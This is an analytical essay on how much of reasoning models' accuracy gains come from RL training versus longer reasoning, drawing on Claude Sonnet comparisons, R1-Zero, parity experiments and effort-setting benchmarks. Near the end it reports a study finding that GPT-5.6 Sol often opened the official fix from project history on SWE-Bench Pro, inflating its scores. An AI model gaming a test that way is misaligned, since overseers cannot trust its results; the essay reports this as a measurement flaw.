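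Ord's boundary seems better for a question about length, since there is no good reason to count some extra tokens as length and others as training. But it required Ord to estimate a score, whereas Ho and Berg used one that Epoch AI had measured. Even 3.7 Sonnet's shortest responses were two to three times as long as 3.5 Sonnet's, so Ord extended the line past the last point, and the estimate depends on the line's shape.

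Accuracy can't fall below zero, so a straight line can't hold at every length. If 3.5 Sonnet scored 5% on Mock AIME and the line passed 4 points above that, the line would reach zero at half of 3.5 Sonnet's length. An S-shaped curve flattens near zero, so it gives a higher estimate for 3.7 Sonnet at 3.5 Sonnet's length. In this example, a logistic curve through the same two ends of 3.7 Sonnet's range would give an RL boost of about 8 or 9 points, roughly a sixth of the gain. Ord acknowledges that the straight line accounts for some of the extreme ratio on Mock AIME, and reports that the RL boost stayed substantially smaller than the gain from length with every S-shaped curve. The general conclusion therefore holds, but 92% is too precise, because an error of 4 points in the extended line would either double the RL boost or remove it.

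The leftmost point on the line is also weak because it comes from the model with extended thinking off, while the other points come from the model with it on. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says that an instruction in the system prompt sets the mode, that Anthropic trained the model in extended thinking with reinforcement learning, and that with it off the model answers more concisely "without showing its work". If a token of extended thinking improves performance more than a token of ordinary explanation, part of the rise along the line comes from the change of mode and not from length. The curve for ordinary responses would then be flatter, so 3.7 Sonnet would do better at 3.5 Sonnet's response length than Ord's line implies, and the RL boost would be larger.

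### The score that nobody measured

Counting the gain in the opposite order, with length first, requires 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy when it reasons for 30 times its usual length. The model had no extended thinking mode, and Ord's charts show it as a single point on each benchmark. So neither the amount 3.5 Sonnet would have gained from longer reasoning nor the size of the interaction between RL training and reasoning length can be estimated from these data.

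When length is counted first, the split depends on how much 3.5 Sonnet would have gained from more tokens. If it would have gained nothing on MATH level 5, length would contribute nothing and training would account for all 34 points. If it would have improved as steeply as 3.7 Sonnet, length would account for 28 points and training for 6 in either order, with no interaction. Between these two cases, training's share with length counted first ranges from 18% to 100%, and its Shapley value, the average over both orders, ranges from 18% to 59%. On Mock AIME, where Ord credits training with only 8%, the Shapley value could be as high as 54%.

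A comparison published by Anthropic suggests that the truth lies between the extremes. Anthropic tested both models on OSWorld, a benchmark in which an AI model operates a computer by clicking and typing, and varied the number of steps they could take. Both improved with more steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started slightly ahead, and its lead grew as the number of steps rose, which is a positive interaction, in percentage points, between the newer weights and extra steps. A step on a computer differs from a line of reasoning, however, so the sizes of these effects may be quite different in mathematics.

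Ord's main concern is the cost of using these models, and Ord's order suits it. A developer who held 3.7 Sonnet to its predecessor's length would lose about 28 of the 34 points gained on MATH level 5, if the line is right, whatever 3.5 Sonnet might have done with more tokens. But this doesn't show that the developer could have had those 28 points without the training. Ord says that the training taught the model to make productive use of longer chains of thought, yet in this split, everything those chains achieve still counts as a gain from length. The data support well the claim that most of the gain requires longer reasoning, but we would need the missing score for 3.5 Sonnet with more tokens to show that longer reasoning rather than training produced most of it.

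### Whether 3.5 Sonnet was the starting model

Both analyses assume that Anthropic made 3.7 Sonnet by giving 3.5 Sonnet reasoning training. Ho and Berg describe this assumption as "reading some tea leaves". They base it on a sentence in the announcement where Anthropic calls 3.7 Sonnet in its standard mode "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". An upgrade could include much more than RL training on checkable problems.

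Anthropic almost certainly also trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet on newer text than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives April 2024 as the end of the training data for 3.5 Sonnet and November 2024 for 3.7 Sonnet, and practising on problems with known answers would not teach a model seven months of news. Anthropic may have continued the pre-training of an existing model or pre-trained a new one.

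The system card lists an early snapshot of 3.7 Sonnet "with minimal finetuning" among the versions Anthropic tested during development. The released 3.5 Sonnet had been through extensive finetuning, the further training that turns a raw pre-trained model into an assistant. This snapshot is therefore more likely to have come from an earlier stage of 3.5 Sonnet, or from a different pre-trained model, than from the released 3.5 Sonnet. The card also describes new training on how to handle borderline requests, which reduced unnecessary refusals by 45% in standard mode. Some of the difference between the two models is therefore unrelated to reasoning, though this change probably had little effect on mathematics scores.

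Ord anticipated this problem and argued that it could only strengthen the conclusion. If 3.7 Sonnet began from something better than 3.5 Sonnet, the RL boost includes the benefit of that start, and the true effect of RL training at the old length is even smaller. This holds if the real starting model wrote about as much as 3.5 Sonnet did. If it already wrote twice as much, some of the gain that Ord credits to length came before the RL training. Length's share of the remaining gain might then be higher or lower, depending on how far the real starting model fell below the line.

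Better pre-training may also have made 3.7 Sonnet more able to benefit from long reasoning. That would make the line steeper for a reason unrelated to RL, and the 28 points on MATH level 5 would then depend on pre-training, RL training and longer reasoning. Ord's argument supports the claim that RL training does little for accuracy at short lengths, but not any estimate of how much RL training contributes at long ones.

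Other pairs of models have similar problems, which is partly why this pair matters so much. Ho and Berg note that OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. DeepSeek published far more about its models, but it trained V3, the starting point for R1, partly on the output of an earlier version of R1. V3 had therefore already learned something from a reasoning model.

### The positions of Hendrycks and You

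Ord says the analysis was a response to two people who had disputed the importance of longer reasoning. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that RL training makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that the rise in token budgets was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling up RL training.

Ord's figures test Hendrycks's claim only at short lengths. At the length of 3.5 Sonnet's responses, the newer weights added 4 to 9 points. It is hard to call the newer model much better on that basis, although a rise from 5% to 9% would nearly double the number of problems solved. At 30 times that length, the fixed-length training effect on MATH level 5 could be anywhere from 6 to 34 points across the two cases above. Hendrycks could therefore be right about models that both reason at length, even if Ord is right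 about models that both answer briefly.

You's claim concerns later models, so no analysis of a first reasoning model and its predecessor can settle it. Even if longer responses accounted for nine tenths of that first gain, developers might obtain the next gain with responses of the same length. In an article for Epoch AI on how far reasoning training can scale, You argued that developers still had room to increase it. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute on reasoning training for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier, but You expected this pace to slow, perhaps within a year, to the growth rate of training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. The article is about the supply of training compute and does not estimate how much of o3's improvement came through longer responses. In it, You also allowed that better data or algorithms, rather than more compute, might have caused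 most of the progress so far.

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less verbose between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which gives some support to You's view that length need not keep rising. But Epoch AI agreed with Ord that RL training makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. It added that earlier models could not have done some of these tasks with any amount of reasoning. If the new weights also fail at those tasks when they answer briefly, the whole gain on them comes from the interaction between the new weights and longer reasoning, as it did for the guesser.

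## Training runs in which accuracy and length rise together

A developer's record of a single training run avoids one weakness of the Claude comparison, because the starting model is known. In most such runs, though, the model writes more as training goes on, so each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) differs from the one before it in both weights and reasoning length. Developers usually publish the record as a curve of accuracy against training steps or compute, so readers can easily credit the whole rise in accuracy to RL training.

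### R1-Zero's accuracy and length

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its average response length rose almost in a straight line over the first 8,000 steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the token budget for training from 32,768 to 65,536, and accuracy and length both jumped. An earlier version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, with charts that stop at about 8,000 steps, gives an accuracy of 71.0%, so roughly 7 points of the 62-point gain seem to have come after that.

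The jump suggests that the length limit was holding accuracy back, since raising the limit doesn't itself teach the model any mathematics. But DeepSeek kept training the model after raising it, so even in this case the weights and the length changed together. The word "wait", often a sign that a model is checking its work, was nearly absent early in the run and became much more common after step 8,000. The model may have learned a new skill, or the higher limit may have made an existing skill more useful.

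DeepSeek measured each checkpoint's accuracy on AIME problems but its response length on the training problems, so these measurements don't show how long each checkpoint reasoned on the AIME. Length could differ greatly between the two sets of problems. The finished R1, a later model, writes fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens in its benchmark tests, but the cap did not equalize reasoning length, because a checkpoint that writes 500 tokens and one that writes 9,000 both fit under it.

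Responses can grow longer without becoming more accurate. DeepSeek had earlier tried the same kind of training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses also grew longer but tended to be repetitive, and the models' AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that GRPO penalizes long wrong answers too lightly, which may explain some of the lengthening.

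### What OpenAI's training curve contains

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, includes a two-panel chart of pass@1 on the AIME, the share of problems solved in one attempt. One panel plots this against the compute used for RL training and the other against the compute used to answer, both on logarithmic scales. If OpenAI used the same weights throughout the answering panel, that panel may well show something close to the effect of length. The effect of training in the other panel is harder to separate from length, because OpenAI doesn't give the reasoning length at any of its points. OpenAI says that o1 ran at its maximum test-time setting unless otherwise specified. If that applies to the training panel, every checkpoint could reason at length, but the early ones may have stopped much sooner.

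Ord used this chart to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer takes about 10,000 times as much RL training. Over a roughly 100-fold increase in computing, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% in the answering panel but only from about 33% to 66% in the training panel. The training slope is about half as steep, so the same gain needs twice as many factors of ten. OpenAI's later training curve for o3 roughly fits this estimate. Epoch AI calls these data thin because the chart has few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. The slope also depends on the training algorithm. In one study at a much smaller scale, accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with an improved method as with GRPO.

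The discussion of Ord's post produced a simple argument that growing length may explain part of this slow return. A training step costs roughly in proportion to the number of tokens the model writes during it. If response length grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it nearly did for R1-Zero, the cost of n steps is:

total computing ∝ 1 + 2 + 3 + … + n ≈ n² ÷ 2

Using a hundred times as much compute therefore gives only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, it will rise half as steeply with the logarithm of compute, which is the difference in slope that Ord found.

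The same arithmetic affects how much of the gain belongs to training. After ten times the steps, the model also writes ten times as much. The answering panel shows about 30 points for every tenfold increase in computing, so ten times the length could account for about 30 of the 33 points in the training panel. With slower growth in length, less of the gain would come from longer reasoning:

| How length grows during training | Steps bought by 100 times the computing | Increase in length | Gain from length, in points |
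|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 times | none | 0 |
| With the square root of the steps | 22 times | 4.6 times | 20 |
| In proportion to the steps | 10 times | 10 times | 30 |

The training panel is therefore compatible with a fixed-length training effect of either 33 points or 3. R1-Zero comes close to the bottom row. If its training compute is measured only by the tokens it wrote, the last hundredfold increase ran from about step 500 to step 8,000, and its responses grew from about 1,000 tokens to 9,000 over those steps. But R1-Zero is a different model, and OpenAI hasn't published how much o1's responses grew. The calculation also assumes that early checkpoints would have gained as much from longer reasoning as the model in the answering panel did. If training made the model better at using extra tokens, part of the 30 points comes from an interaction between training and length.

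### Different accuracy at the same length

In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), working with ByteDance, plotted accuracy against reasoning length. They trained Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model, to imitate about 6,000 worked solutions to programming problems, then gave it RL training on about 10,000 problems. They tested its checkpoints on 456 difficult competition problems, counting a solution as correct only if it passed every test. Across checkpoints, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of tokens.

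This line resembles the one Ord drew for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Ord's points all come from one set of weights, while each point on the ByteDance line comes from a different checkpoint. The ByteDance slope therefore includes whatever the model learned between checkpoints as well as the benefit of writing more. Zhang and colleagues call the trend a regularity of their own setup, not a universal law, and they shifted it in two ways.

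In one approach, Zhang and colleagues trained the model to check solutions before training it to write them. In this warm-up, the model read a problem and a proposed program, reasoned for about 10,000 tokens on average and judged whether the program was correct. The researchers rewarded correct judgments, then gave the model the usual RL training on writing solutions. Without the warm-up, accuracy levelled off at about 0.33 once responses averaged some 70,000 tokens, but with it, accuracy reached about 0.38 at a similar length.

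The gap of 5 points, or about 23 problems, can't come from a difference in average length. Weights therefore affect accuracy even when models reason for equally long, so no single curve relates tokens to accuracy across models. But because the gap compares two trained models, it doesn't show how much either run changed accuracy at a fixed length. Measuring that would require the starting model's accuracy at 70,000 tokens.

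The gap also does not isolate skill at checking, because the warm-up changed several other things. Zhang and colleagues added about 2,000 worked examples of checking to the initial imitation stage, taken from a model that had already been through RL training. The checking stage then used about 160,000 programs written in earlier RL runs, each labelled right or wrong by running it. The warmed-up model therefore received extra training, on data that itself came from earlier RL training. Checking practice alone raised its accuracy at writing solutions from about 0.20 to 0.26, so it already led by about the final margin before the main training began.

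Unfinished answers may also contribute to the gap. Zhang and colleagues cut responses off at 90,000 tokens and marked them wrong. Since responses averaged 70,000 tokens, many must have come close to that limit. A model that finished more often would score higher at the same average length, even if its finished solutions were no better.

The other change was to the reward for long correct answers. Normally, a correct answer earned the full reward at 89,999 tokens and nothing past 90,000. Zhang and colleagues instead drew the limit at random between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens, so a correct answer of 75,000 tokens earned half the reward on average. Accuracy then rose more steeply with length. This is further evidence that the slope depends on how the model was trained and can't be used as a general measure of how much extra tokens improve accuracy.

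Developers can't simply keep lengthening responses, because each token in a very long response takes more compute to process as the model has more earlier text to take into account. In their training, one step took around four hours on 256 processors when responses averaged about 100,000 tokens. At such lengths, the gain per unit of RL compute would fall even faster than in the calculation for o1, where every token takes the same amount of compute.

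### A task in which all the gain comes through length

RL training can raise accuracy just by making a model write longer answers that it already knows how to write. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using small transformers trained to compute parity, which here means the product of a string of numbers that are each 1 or −1. Some training examples gave only the answer, while longer ones also gave the running product after each number. The long form is easy to learn because each step multiplies only two numbers. Nearly 13 million examples were not enough for a model to learn to give the product of 50 numbers directly.

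When a quarter of the examples were long, pre-training produced a model that used the long form about a quarter of the time and got those answers right. The rest of the time it guessed. If p is the share of long answers, its accuracy is:

accuracy = p + ½ × (1 − p)

With p at 25%, accuracy is 62.5%. The simplest RL method that Tsilivis and colleagues used trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. All the long answers survive this selection, but only half of the short ones do, so the new share of long answers is:

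new p = p ÷ (p + ½ × (1 − p)) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

Each round doubles the odds of a long answer. The share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, then to 57%, 73% and 84%, although the model gets no better at either long or short answers. Even if only 1% of its answers were long at first, six rounds would bring the share above a third.

That threshold matters because tests often use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. After the first number, the model either stops or continues, and continuing is more probable only when p is above one third. Accuracy can therefore jump when p crosses this threshold. In experiments with 50 numbers, RL training raised greedy accuracy from 50%, the same as guessing, to 100% as answers grew from 1 token to 50.

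Here, short answers are right 50% of the time and long answers 100% of the time, both before and after RL training. Training therefore has no effect at either fixed length, there is no interaction, and decomposing the gain in either order attributes all 50 points to length. Selecting samples by length is a fair test in this case, because the model's choice between short and long answers doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. But RL training caused the entire gain, by making the model write long answers. A developer who skipped training because its fixed-length effect was zero would still have a model that guesses, unless something else, such as a suitable prompt, made it write long answers.

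The mechanism works only if the model has already learned the long solution. When Tsilivis and colleagues began RL training too early, answers grew longer but the model sometimes never learned to solve the task. They found the same limit with multiplication. RL training raised greedy accuracy on 5-digit numbers from almost zero to about 100%, but it failed in the hardest setting, where the numbers had 7 digits and only 10% of the examples were long, because pre-training had not taught the model the long method.

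Experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues with Llama, a family of language models from Meta, suggest that ordinary RL training has effects beyond the parity mechanism. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems, with the reasoning removed from 95% of the worked solutions. RL training quickly made long responses with reasoning common and raised accuracy to that of a model trained on full solutions. Accuracy and length then both kept rising, and the responses no longer resembled the worked solutions. The early gain fits the parity mechanism. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the later gain may draw on other material from pre-training, but it is unknown how much of that gain comes from skill and how much from length.

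### When RL training fails to lengthen reasoning

Accuracy can also rise without any growth in length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 77.4% on 500 MATH problems and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME. Its average response length fell at first and then grew again, but never exceeded the starting length. Greater average length therefore can't explain the 25-point gain on MATH.

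Some of that gain may not come from better mathematics. The starting model scored only 2.4% on general multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, where guessing should give about 10%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. RL training fixes this quickly, and the improvement counts as a fixed-length training effect even though the model reasons no better.

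The later increase in length may not have been a sign of progress either. Responses grew longer as the model moved back towards its starting behavior, and Yeo and colleagues suspect that the usual penalty for drifting from that behavior was restoring the original, longer responses. They also found no real increase in words such as "recheck" and "alternatively" as accuracy rose. Someone who saw only a plot of length could have mistaken the run for a small version of R1-Zero's.

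In other runs, responses grew so long that accuracy collapsed. Yeo and colleagues first trained two models to imitate another model's long reasoning, then rewarded them only for correct answers. Responses kept growing until many exceeded the 16,000-token limit. A different reward, which favored short correct answers and punished short wrong answers more than long ones, made training more stable. After enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. Penalizing repetition shortened responses and raised scores.

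With the same number of training examples, a limit of 8,000 tokens gave better results than either 4,000 or 16,000. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that a model needs more training to learn to use a larger limit. If so, the benefit of a larger limit depends on how far training has gone, which means the effects of the weights and length interact.

### Testing every checkpoint at several budgets

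To separate the two changes within a run, an experimenter could test each checkpoint at several token budgets and record how much it actually wrote. An invented run with three checkpoints might give these accuracies:

| Checkpoint | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 9,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **20%** | 24% | 26% |
| Middle | 28% | **44%** | 52% |
| End | 30% | 54% | **80%** |

The figures in bold are the accuracies at each checkpoint's usual length. A published training curve would show only these, rising from 20% to 80%. Each column shows the effect of training at a fixed length, and each row shows the effect of length at a single checkpoint.

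The middle checkpoint also narrows the gap between the results of the two counting orders. With only the start and the end, training gets 10 of the 60 points if it is counted first and 54 if length is counted first. With the middle checkpoint, the experimenter can split the gain in each half of the run separately. Training then gets 8 + 10 = 18 points if it is counted first in each half, and 20 + 28 = 48 if length is. More checkpoints would narrow the gap further. If accuracy changes smoothly, the two totals eventually converge, because each small step contains very little interaction between training and length.

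The result would describe one particular run. Another run with the same starting and final weights and response lengths could have a different split if its responses lengthened earlier. The result may be enough for a developer who wants to know what the extra tokens contributed during this run, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen if the starting model were made to reason at length without any training.

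The test can take little compute, because an experimenter can generate each checkpoint's responses once and force answers at several points. This fills in the cells to the left of the bold figures, which are enough to count training first at every step. If the checkpoints are closely spaced, each one's responses have to be shortened only slightly to match the length of the previous checkpoint's. However, each interruption may lower accuracy a little, and over hundreds of steps these small errors could add up to a large one.

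Zhang and colleagues ran a related test on three checkpoints from the warmed-up run: one after the initial imitation stage, one after practice at checking, and one after RL training on writing solutions. They sampled up to 256 attempts per problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, against the total number of tokens. The last checkpoint had the highest pass@k at every token total. With 256 attempts, it solved about 73% of the problems, while the two earlier checkpoints solved 57–59%.

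The result is evidence against the parity mechanism as a full explanation of this run. If RL training had only made existing solutions more common, 256 attempts should have brought the earlier checkpoints close to the last one, unless those solutions appeared less than about once in several hundred attempts. However, many separate attempts are not the same as one long chain of thought, and pass@k counts a right answer even if the model couldn't have picked it out from the others.

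## Effort settings within one model

The weights and the reasoning length change together during a training run, but afterward a user can often change the length alone. Most recent reasoning models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that makes the model reason for less or more time without changing its weights. When one model is tested at every setting, any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the setting. Whether it comes from reasoning length depends on what else the setting changes, and developers build these settings in several ways.

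### How developers build an effort setting

The simplest method is a hard limit. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3 models as enforcing a thinking budget by interrupting the reasoning. This is a form of budget forcing.

Other developers train the model to respond to the setting. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one such method in detail. During RL training, DeepSeek put a line at the start of the model's instructions giving an effort number from 1 to 100. The model answered each problem several times at each of several effort levels, and DeepSeek subtracted a penalty for length from each answer's reward:

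penalty = k(b) × (reasoning tokens ÷ reference length), up to a fixed maximum

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) ÷ τ)

Here b is the effort number, b_min is the lowest level used in training, k₀ is the penalty rate at that level, and τ controls how quickly the rate falls as effort rises. Suppose that b_min is 50, τ is 25, and 10,000 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.1 at the lowest level. The same tokens then reduce it by 0.037 at an effort of 75 and by 0.014 at 100. If a right answer earns 1, the extra tokens increase the expected reward at the lowest level only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points, while at 100 a rise of 1.4 points is enough.

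The effort setting therefore works like a penalty on each token. DeepSeek compared each answer only with others to the same problem at the same effort level, so it never compared a long answer at effort 100 with a short one at effort 50. Users choose between low, high and max, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100 and all use the same weights.

This design makes the accuracy-token curve likely to flatten somewhat at higher effort settings. A model that responded perfectly to the per-token penalty would stop reasoning when further tokens would add too little accuracy to offset it. Since the penalty is lower at each higher setting, the last tokens written there would also add less accuracy.

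DeepSeek had built the settings of its previous model differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that each of three modes had its own length penalty and context limit during RL training, and that the highest mode also added a special instruction. Sun and colleagues write that DeepSeek trained specialist models under these conditions and combined them by distillation. They also describe three other designs. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords. Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model with a continuous effort value and a penalty per token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was penalized only for exceeding a token budget set for each problem, and in agent tasks that budget included the text of the model's tool calls. Settings with the same name can therefore come from different kinds of training.

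### GPT-6 Astra at five settings

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five effort settings under one model name. The scores and token counts below come from a page also titled *GPT-6 Astra* by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models. Its Intelligence Index combines tests of knowledge work, coding and science into one score. The last column shows the gain in score over the previous setting per doubling of the token count. From low to medium, for example, this is 9 ÷ log₂(18.2 ÷ 10.3), or 11.0.

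| Setting | Score | Output tokens, in millions | Minutes per task | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | – |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 2.7 |

Across the whole range of effort settings, GPT-6 Astra gained 14 points by using 5.3 times as many tokens, or 5.8 points per doubling of tokens. Most of the gain came at the lower settings. Going from high to max slightly more than doubled the tokens but added only 2 points. The scores are rounded to whole numbers, so although high and extra high have the same score, the true change between them could be anything from −1 to +1. But rounding can't explain the overall flattening, because even allowing for it, the first step gained at least 9.7 points per doubling and the stretch from high to max gained at most 2.8.

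The slope also depends on the tests. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra scored 50 at medium effort and 53 at max, a gain of 3 points, compared with 5 on the newer version. A figure such as "5.8 points per doubling" therefore describes one model on one set of tests.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a flatter curve. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its score rose from 58 at low to 66 at max while its output grew elevenfold, or about 2.3 points per doubling. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports scores of 38, 43, 47, 50 and 49 from low to max on a later version of the index. In the first test, the weights weren't quite constant because Anthropic's system passed requests that it flagged as unsafe to other Claude models, which wrote about 4% of the output tokens. If that share varied between settings, a small part of the difference in scores came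 from the other models' weights.

### Diminishing and negative returns

In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found diminishing returns at the highest effort settings in every model family they could check. Most of their data on commercial models came from Artificial Analysis. They measured efficiency as the percentage-point gain divided by the factor by which token use grew, so the token ratios below are derived from their figures.

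| Model and test | Change of setting | Tokens | Change in points | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | high to extra high | 1.7 times | +0.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | medium to extra high | 5.9 times | +1.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | medium to extra high | 2.3 times | +2.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | medium to extra high | 3.3 times | −0.5 | −0.3 |
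| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | high to max | 2.7 times | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | high to max | 1.6 times | +2.4 | 3.7 |

Their own measure, points gained divided by the token multiple, exaggerates the decline because it falls even when every doubling adds the same number of points. If each doubling added 5 points, four times the tokens would add 10 points and score 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, while sixteen times the tokens would add 20 points and score only 1.25. Measuring points per doubling avoids this problem, and most gains are still small. This may be partly because strong models have little left to gain on tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The largest gain per doubling in the table is on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions.

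Wani and colleagues attribute the two losses to overthinking, in which extra reasoning leads the model away from a right answer. They may be right, but the 1.7-point loss on GPQA Diamond amounts to only three or four of its 198 questions. Sun and colleagues saw similar reversals when they ran eight models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. At extra high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73. However, each task ran only once per setting. When they repeated a similar test four times, tasks switched from solved to unsolved about as often as expected by chance.

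Truncation can also make high effort look harmful. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate the two problems by writing accuracy as a product:

accuracy = share of responses finished × accuracy among finished responses

Suppose a higher effort setting raises accuracy among finished responses from 80% to 84%, but the share that finishes within the token budget falls from 98% to 90%. Overall accuracy drops from 78.4% to 75.6%, although the reasoning improved. Kaiser and colleagues found a real case of this in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was usually right when it finished but often reached the token limit first. A drop in accuracy at the highest setting is therefore weak evidence of overthinking unless the experimenter reports how many responses finished.

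### Equal labels and unequal lengths

An effort label doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that both models scored 53 at max effort, but GPT-6 Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000. GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort wrote slightly less than Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort.

Models also differ greatly in how much they write for the same amount of work. Kaiser and colleagues gave 25 models puzzles that required tracking changes to several people, and counted the conditions and updates a solver had to process in each puzzle. The models wrote between 13.7 and 127 tokens per condition or update. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), which tested 57 models on choosing the right meaning of a word, treats comparisons as fair only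 within one effort tier. This rule is sensible for comparing products as their developers offer them, but it doesn't hold reasoning length equal.

The benefit of higher effort also varies with the model's weights, even on the same problems. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, Ekekezie (2026) asked models to settle disputes such as which dose is the "previous" one when a doctor has already raised a dose from 15 to 20 mg and now proposes 25 mg. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with reasoning turned off and 0.942 at the top setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 0.94 at every setting, so it had almost nothing to gain. The test used only ten basic examples, but the contrast is large.

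### What the curve measures

An effort curve fills only the trained-weights row of the four-cell table of accuracies. It measures the length effect after RL training, but not how much the starting model would have gained from longer reasoning. Like the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it therefore gives neither the effect of training nor the interaction between training and length.

The measurement is still useful because it shows what a user can gain by paying for more tokens, and how much accuracy a developer would lose by limiting a finished model to short reasoning. It also requires no assumptions about how the model was trained, so outsiders can make it for commercial models without seeing the starting weights.

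Measuring more of the table requires testing the starting model at several settings too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test. Beam's developers trained the model with an effort input and a penalty proportional to length, then measured pass@1 on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks, at different settings for four checkpoints. One checkpoint was from before RL training, after the model had learned to imitate worked examples, and three were from during it. RL training widened the range of settings over which higher effort improved the score. Training and extra reasoning therefore interacted, since the benefit of extra reasoning depended on training.

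The developers plotted these scores against both the requested effort and the number of tokens written. The second plot matters because a checkpoint from before RL training may not have learned to write more at higher effort settings. If its output barely lengthens, a flat curve in the first plot shows only that the setting doesn't work yet, and whether longer reasoning would improve its accuracy is still unknown.

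### What changes besides length

An effort setting isolates the effect of reasoning length only if it affects accuracy through length alone, and effort settings don't fully meet this condition. Economists require the same of an instrument, a variable they use to change one possible cause without changing anything else.

One problem is that a developer may have trained the model's behavior at each setting. With DeepSeek's penalty, RL training rewards brief methods at low effort and longer ones at high effort. At the low setting, the model then uses a separate way of answering briefly that it learned in training, rather than producing the first part of what it would have written at max. Its answers may be far more accurate than those from a long chain of thought cut off at the same point. The measured length effect will therefore be smaller than truncation would suggest, and part of the accuracy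 at low effort comes from RL training. The slope also depends on the developer's choices. DeepSeek notes that a smaller τ tends to make behavior differ more between effort levels, so two developers could start from the same model and produce different curves.

Sun and colleagues found that agents used very different methods at different effort settings. On SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent fixes problems in real software projects, the original test files included each project's history, which could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the share of tasks it solved at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Much of its success at high effort had apparently come from finding the official fix. Someone who saw only a plot of accuracy against tokens would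 have attributed that success to longer reasoning.

In the corrected version of the test, all eight models also checked their work more at their highest effort setting than at their lowest. This was true both for tasks they solved at both settings and for tasks they failed at both. Checking is one of the ways longer reasoning is supposed to help, so this change alone doesn't invalidate the comparison. But it means that models use the extra tokens at high effort for a different mix of activities than at low effort.

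The other main problem arises in agent tasks, where effort changes how often the model uses its tools. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article on Claude Opus 4.5, explains that the model's effort setting controls how many tokens it uses for answers and tool calls as well as reasoning. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that raising effort from low to extra high increased the average number of calls to the model from 14.7 to 28.4. The cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because each new call had to process the growing record of earlier ones.

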